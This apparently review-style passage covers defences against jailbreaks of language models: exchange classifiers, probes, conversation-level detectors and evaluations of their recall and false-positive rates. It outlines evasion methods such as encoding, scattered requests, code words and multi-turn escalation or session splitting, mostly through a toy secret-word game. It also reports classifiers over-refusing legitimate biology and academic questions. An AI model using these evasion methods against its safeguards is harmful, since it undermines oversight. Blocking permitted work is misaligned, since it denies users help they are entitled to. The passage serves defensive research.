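Output checks are especially useful against disguised requests. An input detector that can't read Base64 will pass an encoded request for the secret word. If the main model decodes the request and answers "marmalade", an output detector only has to recognize the word. Attackers usually want an answer they can read, and the detector can read it too. Output checks also help against translated requests, but a user who writes in Zulu will often get an answer in Zulu, and checking it helps little if the detector reads Zulu badly.

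Attackers responded by disguising the answers as well. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses in the earlier design. Attackers scattered the pieces of a request through a long harmless text, such as computer code, and had the model put them back together. They also had the model replace sensitive terms with innocent ones. In the marmalade game, a user could agree with the model that "Paris" means yes and "Rome" means no, then ask whether people spread the secret on toast. If the model replies "Paris", a detector that sees only replies can't tell that the answer is yes.

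Disguises also make the main model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack of this kind and to 49% under another. Cunningham and colleagues worried about this gap because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's accuracy less.

Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the reply as the model writes it, along with the earlier conversation, including the agreement about Paris and Rome. If a request was scattered in pieces, the classifier has another chance to catch it once the model starts to reassemble them. The table compares four systems by how often hired attackers found a serious vulnerability, defined as an attack that got the system to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

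| System | Serious vulnerabilities / attack queries | Rate per 1,000 queries | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 / 695,000 | 0.019 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 / 226,000 | 0.009 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 5 / 569,000 | 0.009 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 / 198,000 | 0.005 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

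The probe in the last row is a simple formula that calculates a score from the main model's internal activity. It needs almost no extra computation because the main model has already produced that activity. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the final score combined the scores from both. The probe and classifier tended to make different mistakes, so together they did better than two ordinary classifiers. According to Anthropic, the finished system adds about 1% to the computation required.

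The savings are certain, but the gain in security is less so. The last system's rate is based on a single vulnerability, and its 95% interval runs from almost zero to 0.028 per thousand queries, which includes the first system's rate. Pooling the three newer systems gives 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, or about 0.008 per thousand. This suggests an improvement over the first system, but the difference could still be due to chance. Nobody in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the third system, but experts outside it did, with great effort and automated tools.

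The refusal rate of 0.05% counts every flag, correct or not, so the false-positive rate can hardly be higher. At that rate, the system flags 500 of 1,000,000 queries. But real requests for help with weapons of mass destruction are presumably very rare. If they made up one in every 100,000 queries, at most 10 of the 500 flags would be correct.

### When no single step is harmful

The main objection to judging content is that the intermediate steps of a gradual attack contain nothing harmful. In some of these attacks, harmless messages lead up to a harmful reply. A detector that reads the reply as it is generated can stop it there, and since the earlier replies were harmless, waiting until then lets no harmful content through. This is a good answer to the claim that technique labels are better because they apply earlier. In these attacks, an early warning is useful only if it makes the detector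 more likely to catch the harmful reply.

Training a detector to wait in this way takes some care. The training labels apply to whole exchanges, and two exchanges can open identically although only one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening towards 50%, as though the opening itself were suspect. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this by giving each token *t* a weight in training that depends on the probe's current harm score there, *z*:

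$$w_t = \frac{e^{z_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{z_s/\tau}}$$

With τ = 1, the setting they used, a token with a score of 4 counts about 3,000 times as much as one with a score of −4. The probe can therefore give the innocent opening low scores with almost no penalty, and it learns mainly from where the harm appears. The weighting also heavily penalizes confident false alarms. They averaged scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word could not trigger a block.

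In the other situation, the replies are harmful only in combination, as with the questions about letters, food and toast. Defenders of harm-based detection argue that a detector can judge the accumulated output in context. An exchange classifier receives the earlier answers, and any sensible policy would count three clues that point to marmalade as a leak. This is right in principle, but the evidence is thinner because the vulnerability rates in the table pool gradual attacks with every other kind. A late alarm also does more damage here than in the first case, because by the time the detector can infer the word from the transcript, the user probably can too.

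### The classifiers on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 with the broadest set of classifiers it had used. They cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by collecting its answers. When a classifier flagged a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user received a notice. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure covers more subjects than the 0.05% above and counts whole sessions, so the two aren't comparable. Receiving a weaker answer is also a milder penalty for the user than a refusal.

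In cybersecurity, the classifiers sort requests into four categories, from prohibited uses such as ransomware to benign ones such as debugging. They block the two most dangerous categories and many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this extra blocking the safety margin, and made it unusually wide for Fable 5 so that an attack that gets slightly past the boundary would reach only low-risk material.

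The launch tests give the harm-based view some support. An outside partner sent Fable 5 harmful single-turn cyber requests, and it complied with none of them, even when the partner used any of 30 public jailbreak techniques. An external bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

Within days, researchers at Amazon reported a way around the classifiers. They got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. The US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model until July 1. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass reached only the safety margin, since weaker models could do the same things. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also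 flags more harmless coding requests. A harm-based detector may not need a list of techniques, but its developers still have to respond when someone finds a new one.

Harm-based detectors also raise false alarms. They may not flag novelists, but at launch Fable 5's classifiers blocked almost every question about biology. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model refused 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult academic knowledge. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic rewrote the biology constitution with more detailed exceptions for harmless uses and retrained the classifier. In the company's own tests, this cut the number of biology requests passed to the weaker model by about 85%. The update came in August, two months after launch, and the classifier still blocks professional work in fields such as virology, where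 the same experiment can help develop a vaccine or a weapon.

Anthropic also began keeping all traffic to Fable 5 for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread across many requests. A classifier that checks one conversation at a time can miss these attacks.

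## The case for reading the whole conversation

An exchange classifier reads earlier turns only to judge whether the current reply is harmful. The third proposal is to classify the whole conversation. Its supporters argue that the way the user's intent develops identifies a multi-turn attack. A detector can follow that development even if it has no name for the technique, and before the model gives a forbidden answer. In the toast conversation, the question about toast and the story about the cook are harmless on their own. They become suspicious only because the user had already asked for a secret and the story keeps coming back to it.

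Legitimate conversations also develop over many turns, so a detector that reads the whole conversation still has to distinguish an attacker from a novelist who keeps returning to the same villain.

### Four ways to spread out an attack

Li and colleagues survey 45 multi-turn jailbreak methods, with a final literature search in August 2026. They sort the methods by how the attacker organizes the harmful intent, and work out how much of a conversation a detector would need to recognize each type.

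| Type | What the attacker does | Example in the marmalade game | Scope a detector needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue escalation | Uses early turns to make a later request seem natural | Chats about breakfast, then about a cook, then about her toast | One whole conversation |
| Strategy refinement | Keeps the same goal and plans or revises the approach | Claims to be the developer, meets a refusal and tries a story | Usually one whole conversation |
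| Trajectory branching | Runs related versions of a conversation and learns from all of them | Tries three openings side by side and continues the most promising | Several linked conversations |
| Session splitting | Divides the goal among separate conversations and combines the answers elsewhere | Asks about the letters in one chat and about toast in another | Several linked conversations |

One method can belong to several types. Two reviewers classified the methods independently and agreed on 40 of the 45, then settled the rest by discussion. The survey lists a turn-level scope as enough for some refinement attacks, presumably because the goal stays the same and a single message can reveal it.

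The evidence is better for escalation and refinement than for branching and splitting. Li and colleagues ran experiments on the first two, which suggest that the order of the turns matters as well as their number. They analysed branching and splitting without testing them, because they found no implementations suitable for controlled tests. The argument about scope is still sound for split attacks, since every conversation in such an attack can be harmless on its own.

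### Why scoring turns separately fails

The simplest way to reuse a single-message filter on a conversation is to score every turn and flag the conversation if any turn exceeds the threshold. With a false-positive rate of 1% per turn and independent errors, that rule flags about 18% of harmless 20-turn conversations (1 − 0.99²⁰). Reducing this to 1% of conversations would require a false-positive rate of about 0.05% per turn. A threshold that strict would miss most weak signals, and an attack spread over many turns may produce only weak signals. Errors in a real conversation are unlikely to be independent, since a nurse who asks about one drug dose will probably ask about another. Fewer conversations would then have false alarms, but the nurse's would have several.

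Averaging the scores avoids the build-up of false alarms but hides attacks. If nine turns score 0.1 and one scores 0.9, the average is only 0.18. Giving later turns more weight barely helps. If the suspicious turn comes last and the weights rise steadily from 1 to 2, the average is still only 0.21.

Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, points out another problem with averages. If every turn scores 0.5, the average is 0.5 after two turns or twenty, so persistence doesn't raise the score. Taking the highest score has the same flaw.

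### Adding up the evidence

Corll's alternative is a formula for proxies, which are programs that sit between an application and a language model and inspect each request. Calling another language model to check a request would add 100 to 500 milliseconds, so the formula uses only text patterns and arithmetic.

The proxy first searches each user message for wording in categories such as claims of authority or attempts to change the model's role. Each category has a weight between 0.2 and 0.5, and a message's score is the sum of the weights it matches, up to 1. The formula then combines the message scores:

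$$\text{score} = \min\bigl(1,\; p + 0.45\,m + 0.15\,(k-1) + e + r\bigr)$$

- *p*, the peak, is the highest score of any message.
- *m*, the match ratio, is the share of messages that match at least one category.
- *k* is the number of different categories that appear in the conversation. If there are none, the term is zero.
- *e* is 0.2 if the scores rise over at least three consecutive turns, and otherwise zero.
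- *r* is 0.7 if the user keeps sending nearly the same message, and otherwise zero.

The proxy blocks the request if the conversation's total score reaches 0.7. Suppose a user sends four messages. The second claims that an administrator has given permission and scores 0.3, the fourth tries to change the model's role and scores 0.5, and the others score zero. The total is the peak score of 0.5, plus 0.225 because half of the messages match, plus 0.15 because the matches fall into two categories. That adds up to 0.875, so the proxy blocks the request, although the average message score is 0.2.

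The toast conversation would probably go undetected. Its false claim to be the developer might score 0.3, but the cook, the toast and the deadline match none of the categories. With one match in four messages, the total would be 0.3 + 0.1125, or about 0.41.

In Corll's test, the formula caught 90.8% of 588 attacks and flagged 1.2% of 10,066 harmless conversations. Nearly all the harmless conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The false-positive rate is informative because these conversations are real, although Corll kept only those in which every turn was labeled non-toxic.

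The recall figure is much less informative, because Corll built almost all the attacks by taking sentences that belonged to the detector's own categories and arranging them into conversations. The tuning and test data may also have overlapped. The paper describes a separate test set, but gives the same counts of attacks and harmless conversations for the tuning runs and the final test.

The tuning results also reflect the artificial attacks, which are more uniform than real ones would be. When Corll raised the multiplier of *m* from 0.375 to 0.4, recall rose from 77.4% to 89.8%. At 0.4, a conversation in which every message matches one category of weight 0.3 scores exactly 0.7, so a block of identical attacks crossed the threshold together.

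The formula caught nothing on two other datasets, one of gradual attacks and one of social manipulation. Corll treats these as out of scope because their language is innocuous and the patterns have nothing to match. The formula combines suspicious turns better than averaging does, but it can't help when each turn looks innocent.

### Reading messages first, then the conversation

To recognize an attack made of innocent-looking turns, a detector has to compare what the turns mean. The obvious way is to give the whole conversation as one text to a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. But a transformer compares every token with every other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. A conversation of 24 messages with 256 tokens each requires 6,144², or about 37.7 million, comparisons in each layer.

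*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-level detector built at the security company Zscaler. The first level reads each message separately, which takes 24 × 256² comparisons per layer, a twenty-fourth of the number above. It summarizes each message as a list of 768 numbers and keeps a similar list for every token.

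The second level compares the summaries with one another, using markers for the position and speaker of each message. This step, called self-attention, lets the detector relate a question about toast to an earlier request for a secret. Next, the second level can use cross-attention to look up individual words in any message, since a summary may have lost the important one. The detector then calculates the probability that the conversation is a jailbreak.

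Hu and colleagues tested the detector on 14,038 conversations, 5,856 of them jailbreaks. They also compared it with general-purpose models and removed parts of it to see what each contributed.

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full two-level detector | 92.1% | 2.8% |
| Without looking up individual words | 90.8% | 5.1% |
| Without comparing the summaries | 78.3% | 3.0% |
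| Averaging the summaries instead | 75.6% | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.1% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, reading only the last four turns | 36.2% | 3.4% |

The comparison between versions of the detector is the best evidence in these results for reading the whole conversation. All the versions had the same first level and training data. Replacing the second level with an average lowered recall by 16.5 percentage points and raised the false-positive rate.

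The comparison with Claude is less fair because Hu and colleagues trained their detector on 98,626 conversations, which included many of the same kinds of attack as the test. They removed test conversations that shared openings or endings with the training data, but this doesn't remove a shared style of attack. More than half of the test attacks (3,211) were synthetic conversations made to fill gaps in existing datasets, and the training set contained the same types, such as a single hostile message inserted into a harmless chat.

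The labels may also have favoured the trained detector. Some datasets count any attempt as a jailbreak, while others count only successful ones. Hu and colleagues kept each dataset's own definition. A detector can learn from training which kinds of conversation are labelled as jailbreaks, whereas a general model without that training may apply a different definition. Hu and colleagues do not describe the instructions they gave the Claude models. Even the version of the detector that averaged the summaries came close to Opus 4.7 in recall, with fewer false alarms, so training on similar data probably explains much of the detector's lead.

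The detector's precision of 95.9% also depends on the test set, in which 42% of conversations are attacks. If attacks made up 0.1% of conversations, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 3%.

This detector also cuts each message at 256 tokens and keeps only the last 24 messages, or about 12 turns. It would miss the opening of an attack that began earlier, or a request hidden far down in a long message. The test used whole conversations with only the final reply removed, so it doesn't show how early the detector would have flagged an attack.

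### Compressing the conversation into one prompt

Kim (2026), in *Defensive M2S*, uses an ordinary guard model but shortens the text it reads. Researchers first used M2S, short for "multi-turn to single-turn", for attacks. They found that a multi-turn jailbreak often still worked after they condensed it into one prompt. Kim reasoned that if the condensed version keeps what makes the attack work, a guard model should be able to recognize the attack from it.

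The method deletes the main model's replies and puts the user's messages into a bulleted list, a numbered list or a format resembling computer code. The guard model then labels the list safe or unsafe. For the marmalade game, the list would contain the three questions about letters, food and toast, one below another. For one of the guard models, the method cut the average conversation from 3,231 tokens to 173.

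Training on the compressed lists also takes fewer tokens. Kim assumes that a developer who trains a guard model on full conversations must generate the missing replies and then show the guard every partial conversation, from the first turn to the last. The number of tokens therefore grows with the square of the number of turns. Kim's 779 training conversations came to 15.7 million tokens, compared with 169,000 for the compressed lists. A company that already has the replies in its logs would save less.

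The table gives recall on the attacks in SafeDialBench, averaged over three training runs.

| Guard model | Full conversation | Bulleted list | Numbered list | Code-like format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 75.1% | 24.1% | 24.5% | 17.2% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | 99.0% | 67.6% | 87.8% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 54.9% | 93.8% | 33.6% | 30.6% |

Kim emphasizes Qwen3Guard's 93.8% recall with bullets, which is good for so little text, but the rest of the table makes it hard to trust. Changing the bullets to numbers cuts recall to 33.6%, even though every word of the conversation stays the same. A detector that had learned to follow the user's intent wouldn't depend so heavily on punctuation. The same model's score on full conversations was exactly 54.9% in all three runs, which is odd for models trained separately, so the improvement may partly reflect a faulty baseline. Nemotron with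 the full conversation missed 1% of attacks, about a sixth as many as the best compressed version.

The false-positive rate of that best version is also missing, because Kim measured false positives only for Llama Guard. That test used 93 harmless conversations, so each false positive adds 1.1 percentage points to the rate. In the same small test, Llama Guard caught 98% of attacks with the bulleted format, compared with 24.1% on SafeDialBench.

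Deleting the replies also has drawbacks, as Kim acknowledges. The guard model can't detect whether the main model refused or began to comply. It also can't interpret a message such as "yes, the second one" without the reply that offered the choice.

### When more context makes detection worse

If intent becomes clearer over several turns, a detector should improve as it reads more of them. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* using GradSafe, a detector that other researchers had designed for single prompts.

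GradSafe adds a compliant opening, the word "Sure", after the user's text. It then calculates the gradient, which is the direction in which training would adjust the model's parameters to make that opening more likely. Harmful prompts tend to produce gradients that point in similar directions. GradSafe averages the gradients of some known harmful prompts and measures how closely the new one lines up with the result:

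$$S(x) = \cos\bigl(g(x),\, g_{\text{unsafe}}\bigr)$$

Here *g(x)* is the gradient for text *x*, restricted to the parameters that best separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. A score near 1 means the two directions are nearly the same. The detector needs access to the model's parameters but doesn't have to generate a reply.

To apply this to conversations, Sheta and colleagues joined neighbouring user messages into windows, scored every window and kept the highest score. Window sizes ranged from a single message to all the user messages in the conversation. The main test used Llama 3.1 8B, 537 jailbreak conversations written by people and 2,000 WildChat conversations of similar lengths. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless conversation, so guessing gives 0.5.

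The results depended heavily on the source of the harmless conversations. With windows of three messages, the AUC was 0.98 against 183 harmless conversations written by a language model and 0.76 against real conversations from WildChat. The threshold that worked best on the synthetic set flagged 8.7% of the synthetic conversations and 90.9% of the WildChat ones. The synthetic conversations were polite, on topic and mostly only two turns long. Some WildChat conversations contain jailbreak templates, so a few of the flags were arguably correct, but an operator could not use a detector that flags nine in ten conversations.

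The next table shows the AUC against WildChat for different window sizes. Crescendo is an automated attack that begins with harmless requests and escalates gradually.

| Attacks and model | 1 message | 2 messages | 3 messages | 7 messages | All messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written, Llama 3.1 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Successful Crescendo, Llama 3.1 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
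| Human-written, Qwen2.5 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.59 |

For human-written attacks on Llama, the detector did worse when it read the whole conversation than when it read single messages. This was true even in conversations with at least seven user messages, where the AUC was 0.86 for single messages and 0.74 for the whole history. Sheta and colleagues attribute the drop to dilution, because a message close to the harmful goal produces a strong gradient on its own but a weaker one when joined to harmless messages, much as averaging hid the turn that scored 0.9. They tried subtracting the effect of the harmless context and building the reference direction from multi-turn attacks, but neither helped.

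Dilution doesn't explain all the results. On Qwen2.5, reading the full history worked slightly better than any smaller window, although every result was close to chance. On the 149 successful Crescendo attacks, even scoring single messages worked no better than chance. With longer windows, the attacks scored lower than ordinary conversations, because Crescendo's messages are neutral and formal while real users can be emotional or provocative.

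These results are evidence against the idea that more context always helps, but weaker evidence against reading the whole conversation. The detector wasn't given the model's replies, where the harmful content in a Crescendo attack usually appears. It also treated the joined messages as a single prompt, without representing how one turn led to another. The two-level detector had access to earlier replies and the order of messages, and in its tests the version that used order did much better than the one that averaged.

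### Rules about what follows what

A detector can also represent the order of events explicitly. *SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the survey's) defines ten rules for forbidden sequences in a conversation. It converts each turn into a list of facts from a fixed set of 15, such as whether the user has set a harmful objective and whether the reply gives detailed steps or an effective refusal, then checks those facts against the rules.

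The rules use temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order. One basic form is

$$\mathbf{F}(a \wedge \mathbf{X}\,b),$$

which means that at some point *a* is true and *b* is true on the next turn. In the marmalade game, *a* could be "the user asks for the secret word" and *b* could be "the user continues towards the same goal and the reply gives a real clue". Four of SpecGuard's rules concern a single turn and six connect neighbouring turns. Facts about the history, such as whether an earlier objective is still active, let a rule take account of something that happened long before.

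Every rule requires the main model to have given some substantive help, so suspicious messages alone can't trigger an alarm. This should spare novelists and students whose questions merely look like the start of an attack. In live use, SpecGuard holds each reply until it has checked the rules, so it can still stop the first reply that breaks one. Unlike a neural network's probability of 0.93, each alarm lists the rule, the turns and the supporting text, which lets a reviewer trace a mistake to its source.

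Li, Chen and colleagues report better detection than open-source guard models while limiting false positives. But the logic is exact only once the system has extracted the facts, which still requires interpreting ordinary language. If a user never asks for the word and begins with its number of letters, the system must first infer that there is a forbidden objective, and the rules will not correct a mistake in that inference.

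### Cost, privacy and linked accounts

A live detector has to judge a conversation before it ends, which usually means rereading the history at every turn. At 300 tokens per turn, a 20-turn conversation contains 6,000 tokens, but a detector that rereads everything each time processes 63,000 in total. This takes a lot of compute for a large guard model such as AprielGuard, which has eight billion parameters. The two-level design could reduce this because it reads messages separately, so a live system could store the results for earlier messages.

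Another option is to keep a short running record instead of the full text. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes a detector that tracks how far the topic has drifted, how much the model has disclosed and whether its refusals are softening. The paper also measures how long detection takes, because an alarm raised after a harmful reply can't prevent it. Li and colleagues' survey recommends similar monitoring, with a risk estimate that is updated each turn, and says researchers should test whether the estimate is stable as well as timely.

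A service can run the detector on a single conversation and delete the text when the user leaves. To catch an attack split across conversations, it has to keep something from each one and compare it with the others, as Anthropic does by keeping traffic to Fable 5 for 30 days. Almost all of the stored data will come from honest users, some of whom will have discussed their health or work. A running record takes up less space than a transcript, but a note that someone repeatedly asked about a particular drug is still sensitive.

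Linking accounts makes both problems worse. A service with a million conversations has about 500 billion pairs of conversations. If a detector wrongly linked one innocent pair in a billion, it would raise 500 false alarms. Detecting an attack split among three accounts requires comparing groups of three. An operator could limit the search to accounts that share a payment card or network address, but would then miss attackers whose accounts share neither.

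The detectors tested above all judge one conversation at a time, so their results don't show whether they can detect attacks split across conversations. In their survey, Li and colleagues identify a particular need for standard implementations and datasets for branching and split attacks.

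## Does a list of techniques improve detection?

Giarrusso and colleagues tested whether their taxonomy helps a model detect jailbreaks. Their dataset was too small to train a guard model, so they used GPT-5, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, as the detector, with and without the list of techniques in its prompt. They call the experiments preliminary.

### GPT-5 with and without the list

The researchers started with the 185 conversations in which students had succeeded. They removed attacks on infrastructure, such as extracting the hidden word, because they thought judging whether those users had malicious intent was subjective. That left 91 conversations. GPT-5 read only the user's messages in each one and either named a jailbreak technique or answered "benign".

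| | Caught without the list | Missed without the list |
|---|---|---|
| Caught with the list | 58 | 13 |
| Missed with the list | 2 | 18 |

With the list, GPT-5 caught 71 of the 91 attacks (78.0%), compared with 60 (65.9%) without it.

To check whether this could be luck, only the 15 conversations where the verdict changed matter. If the list made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 13 to 2 is

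$$p = 2\cdot\frac{\binom{15}{0}+\binom{15}{1}+\binom{15}{2}}{2^{15}} = 2\cdot\frac{1+15+105}{32{,}768} \approx 0.007.$$

This calculation is called the exact McNemar test. It also accounts for GPT-5 giving different answers to the same prompt, since random changes should go in both directions equally often. So the list very probably changed the verdicts.

The size of the change is much less certain. The 95% interval is about 68% to 85% for the 78.0% figure, and about 4 to 20 percentage points for the 12-point gain. Both intervals assume that the conversations are independent. If several of the 13 newly caught attacks came from one student who kept using the same trick, the evidence is weaker than it looks.

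The gain also varied by task. It was largest, at 29.4%, for attacks meant to make the model state falsehoods as fact, and close to zero for attacks seeking information that could cause non-physical harm. If 29.4% means percentage points, it must correspond to 5 conversations out of 17 or 10 out of 34. This task would then account for either nearly half or nearly all of the net gain of 11 conversations.

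This suggests that GPT-5 may have learned from the Sapienza taxonomy what the researchers count as a jailbreak, rather than how to recognize one. The taxonomy lists planting a false premise as a technique, but a user who does this doesn't look much like an attacker if you think of jailbreaks as attempts to get dangerous information. Learning the researchers' definition still makes GPT-5 useful to an operator who shares it. It could also cause false alarms, because people who are honestly mistaken about history or medicine build requests on false premises too.

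### Detecting an attack without naming it

In the other experiment, GPT-5 read both sides of each conversation, except the model's final reply, and named the techniques likely to make the model comply in that reply. Recall here means the share of the human annotators' labels that GPT-5 found.

| Level of the taxonomy | Average recall without the list | Average recall with the list |
|---|---|---|
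| Families | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Techniques | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Variants | 0.17 | 0.23 |

Without the list, GPT-5 described the techniques in its own words, and the researchers matched each description to the closest category in their taxonomy. This makes the comparison a little unfair, because an answer such as "social engineering" could mean persuasion, privilege escalation or both, and the researchers had to choose. With the list in its prompt, GPT-5 could use the annotators' terms, so some of the improvement may be only in wording.

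Giarrusso and colleagues report recall but not precision for this experiment. A detector that named all seven families every time would have a recall of 1 at the top level, so the list might have raised recall simply by prompting GPT-5 to name more techniques.

Either way, the recall is poor for a detector that caught 78% of the attacks. This is partly because a detector can catch an attack from one clue but must find every technique family present to reach full recall. In the four-message marmalade conversation, a detector that identified only the false claim to be the developer would have caught the attack but found only one of the four families.

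This can't be the whole explanation, though. If the automatic and no-technique labels never overlap with the seven families, successful conversations that used any of the families used about 1.9 on average. A detector that caught 78% of these attacks and correctly named just one family in each one it caught would have a recall of roughly 0.4, well above GPT-5's 0.26, so GPT-5 must often have named the wrong family or none.

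The instructions may account for some of these misses. GPT-5 had to name the techniques that were likely to work on the next reply, while the annotators had marked every technique in the conversation. If a user's false claim of authority had failed at the start, GPT-5 could reasonably leave it out, but the omission would count as a miss. Some labels are probably also debatable, and without a measure of how often the annotators agreed, we can't tell what recall a careful person would achieve.

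A "jailbreak" verdict can be useful even when the technique label is wrong. But much of the case for technique labels is that they can show developers what to fix or signal when a detector should be stricter, and both uses require correct labels. If GPT-5 misses about three-quarters of the families, a report on which techniques attackers are using would mostly reflect which ones GPT-5 recognizes.

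### Better detection or more suspicion

All 91 conversations were attacks, so a detector that always answered "jailbreak" would have scored 100%. The false-positive rate is unknown both with and without the list. This is the most serious gap in the experiment, because a page describing dozens of ways to attack a model could easily make GPT-5 more suspicious of every conversation.

GPT-5 could achieve the same gain by flagging conversations somewhat more readily, without getting better at telling attacks from harmless conversations. For a rough calculation, suppose it gives every conversation a score, and the scores of attacks and of harmless conversations follow two bell curves of equal width. Suppose also that without the list it catches 65.9% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless conversations. Lowering the threshold until it catches 78.0% of attacks would raise the false-positive rate to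 about 2.5%. If one conversation in a thousand is an attack, precision would fall from about 6% to 3%.

The experiment also lacked a control prompt of similar length without the taxonomy. The list added length, detail and repeated mentions of attacks at once, and any of these might have changed GPT-5's verdicts. This possibility is worth taking seriously because, in tests reported in *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), two defences that add text to the prompt increased refusals of harmless prompts designed to resemble unsafe requests. Self-Reminder, which reminds the model to behave responsibly, raised the refusal rate by 8.34 percentage points, and RPO, which adds wording found by automated search, raised it by 16.11. On ordinary science, maths and coding questions, refusals stayed below 1% with both defences.

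Those tests show that added safety text can make a model refuse more harmless requests, and that a test using only ordinary questions would miss the problem. They don't show what happened in the Sapienza experiment, because the models tested were diffusion language models, which generate text differently from GPT-5, and they were answering requests rather than acting as detectors.

Excluding infrastructure attacks may have made the list look less useful than it is. The exclusion removed 94 of the 185 successful attacks, including attempts to extract the hidden word. A harm taxonomy has the least to offer against these attacks, and a technique taxonomy should help most.

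OpenAI has since released more capable models than GPT-5. A newer model might gain little from a list because its training already covered most of these techniques, or it might use a long list better. Nobody appears to have published a replication on any model, so the result depends on 15 changed verdicts from one detector.

### Other detectors that learn from attack labels

Many guard models now look for attacks as well as harmful content, but they usually learn only whether a prompt is an attack. *AprielGuard* (2025) reports separate results for safety risks and adversarial attacks. Its attack test contains 18,073 samples from ten public datasets. A good score on this test shows that a model can recognize attacks, but testing whether a list of techniques helps would require comparing the same model with and without one.

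*Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) uses finer labels. It trains a classifier to distinguish categories of jailbreak, then uses it to label a larger collection automatically. The paper organizes its training and test data by these categories, leaving one type of jailbreak out of training at a time. The detector itself still classifies prompts only as jailbreaks or not.

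JBShield comes closer to combining the two kinds of label. According to *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction* (2026), it checks the main model's internal activity for two concepts, toxic content and jailbreak manipulation, and detects a jailbreak when both are active. A novelist's request for help with a story about a friendly burglar might activate the second concept but not the first, in which case JBShield would not raise a false alarm.

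The available figures fit this reasoning. *HE-Guardrail* (2026), a study of guardrails for encrypted prompts, tested three detectors on 1,805 harmless prompts, 1,000 of them from a set designed to provoke unnecessary refusals. JBShield flagged one prompt, GradSafe three and Llama Guard 33. But Llama Guard also rejected more attacks, and the study attributes the other two detectors' low false-positive rates to more permissive rules, not to better detection overall. A detector that requires two signs will always raise fewer alarms than one that requires either sign alone, on attacks as well as on harmless prompts. For example, it would tend to miss the marmalade attack, which contains manipulation but nothing toxic.

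### Models that refuse the form of a jailbreak

The MLCommons benchmark offers a hint of how models react to jailbreak techniques. For version 1.0, published in October 2026, Maple and colleagues selected 264 harmful requests in 11 hazard categories. They sent each request to eight open-weight systems (models that anyone can download), first in its original form and then rewritten with jailbreak techniques. An automated judge classified each reply as safe or unsafe. Across all eight systems, the share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% for the original requests to 18.65% for the rewritten ones.

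The change varied widely between systems. The rise was about 21 percentage points among the three smaller ones, which, given the overall average, implies an average change of roughly zero among the five larger ones. Three of the larger systems, Gemma 4 31B Instruct, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than to the plain requests.

One explanation for why a jailbreak would make these models safer is that they have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, even when they would have answered the same request asked plainly. If so, they may also refuse harmless requests that use the same jailbreak techniques. The benchmark did not include such requests.

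The results by hazard are compatible with this, since a model that reacts to form would have the most room to improve where it had answered plain requests. For indiscriminate weapons, where the systems refused nearly all plain requests, unsafe replies rose from 3.65% to 17.85%. For sexual content, where they refused fewer, unsafe replies fell from 20.31% to 17.67%.

Maple and colleagues consider other explanations and say their results cannot distinguish between them. The models may not have understood some of the rewritten requests, just as GPT-3.5 Turbo had not understood Base64, or they may really be more robust. The judge may also have failed to recognize disguised harmful replies.

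When checked against human labels, the judge marked 16.4% of unsafe replies as safe and 37.9% of safe replies as unsafe. The second rate can't apply to the whole benchmark, because the judge would then have called at least 37.9% of all replies unsafe, twice the share it reported even under attack. The replies used to check the judge were probably harder to judge than average, perhaps because the benchmark as a whole contained more plain refusals. The judge's error rate on the benchmark is therefore unknown, and its errors could easily produce a difference of a few points between two conditions.

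In the benchmark, role-play and template attacks had the highest average rate of unsafe replies, at 35.7%. Encoding tricks, direct instructions to ignore the rules and changes of wording all produced rates between 12.0% and 14.9%, not far above the rate for plain requests. A defender who wanted to block the most effective technique would therefore start with role play, but role play is also a popular and ordinary use of chatbots.

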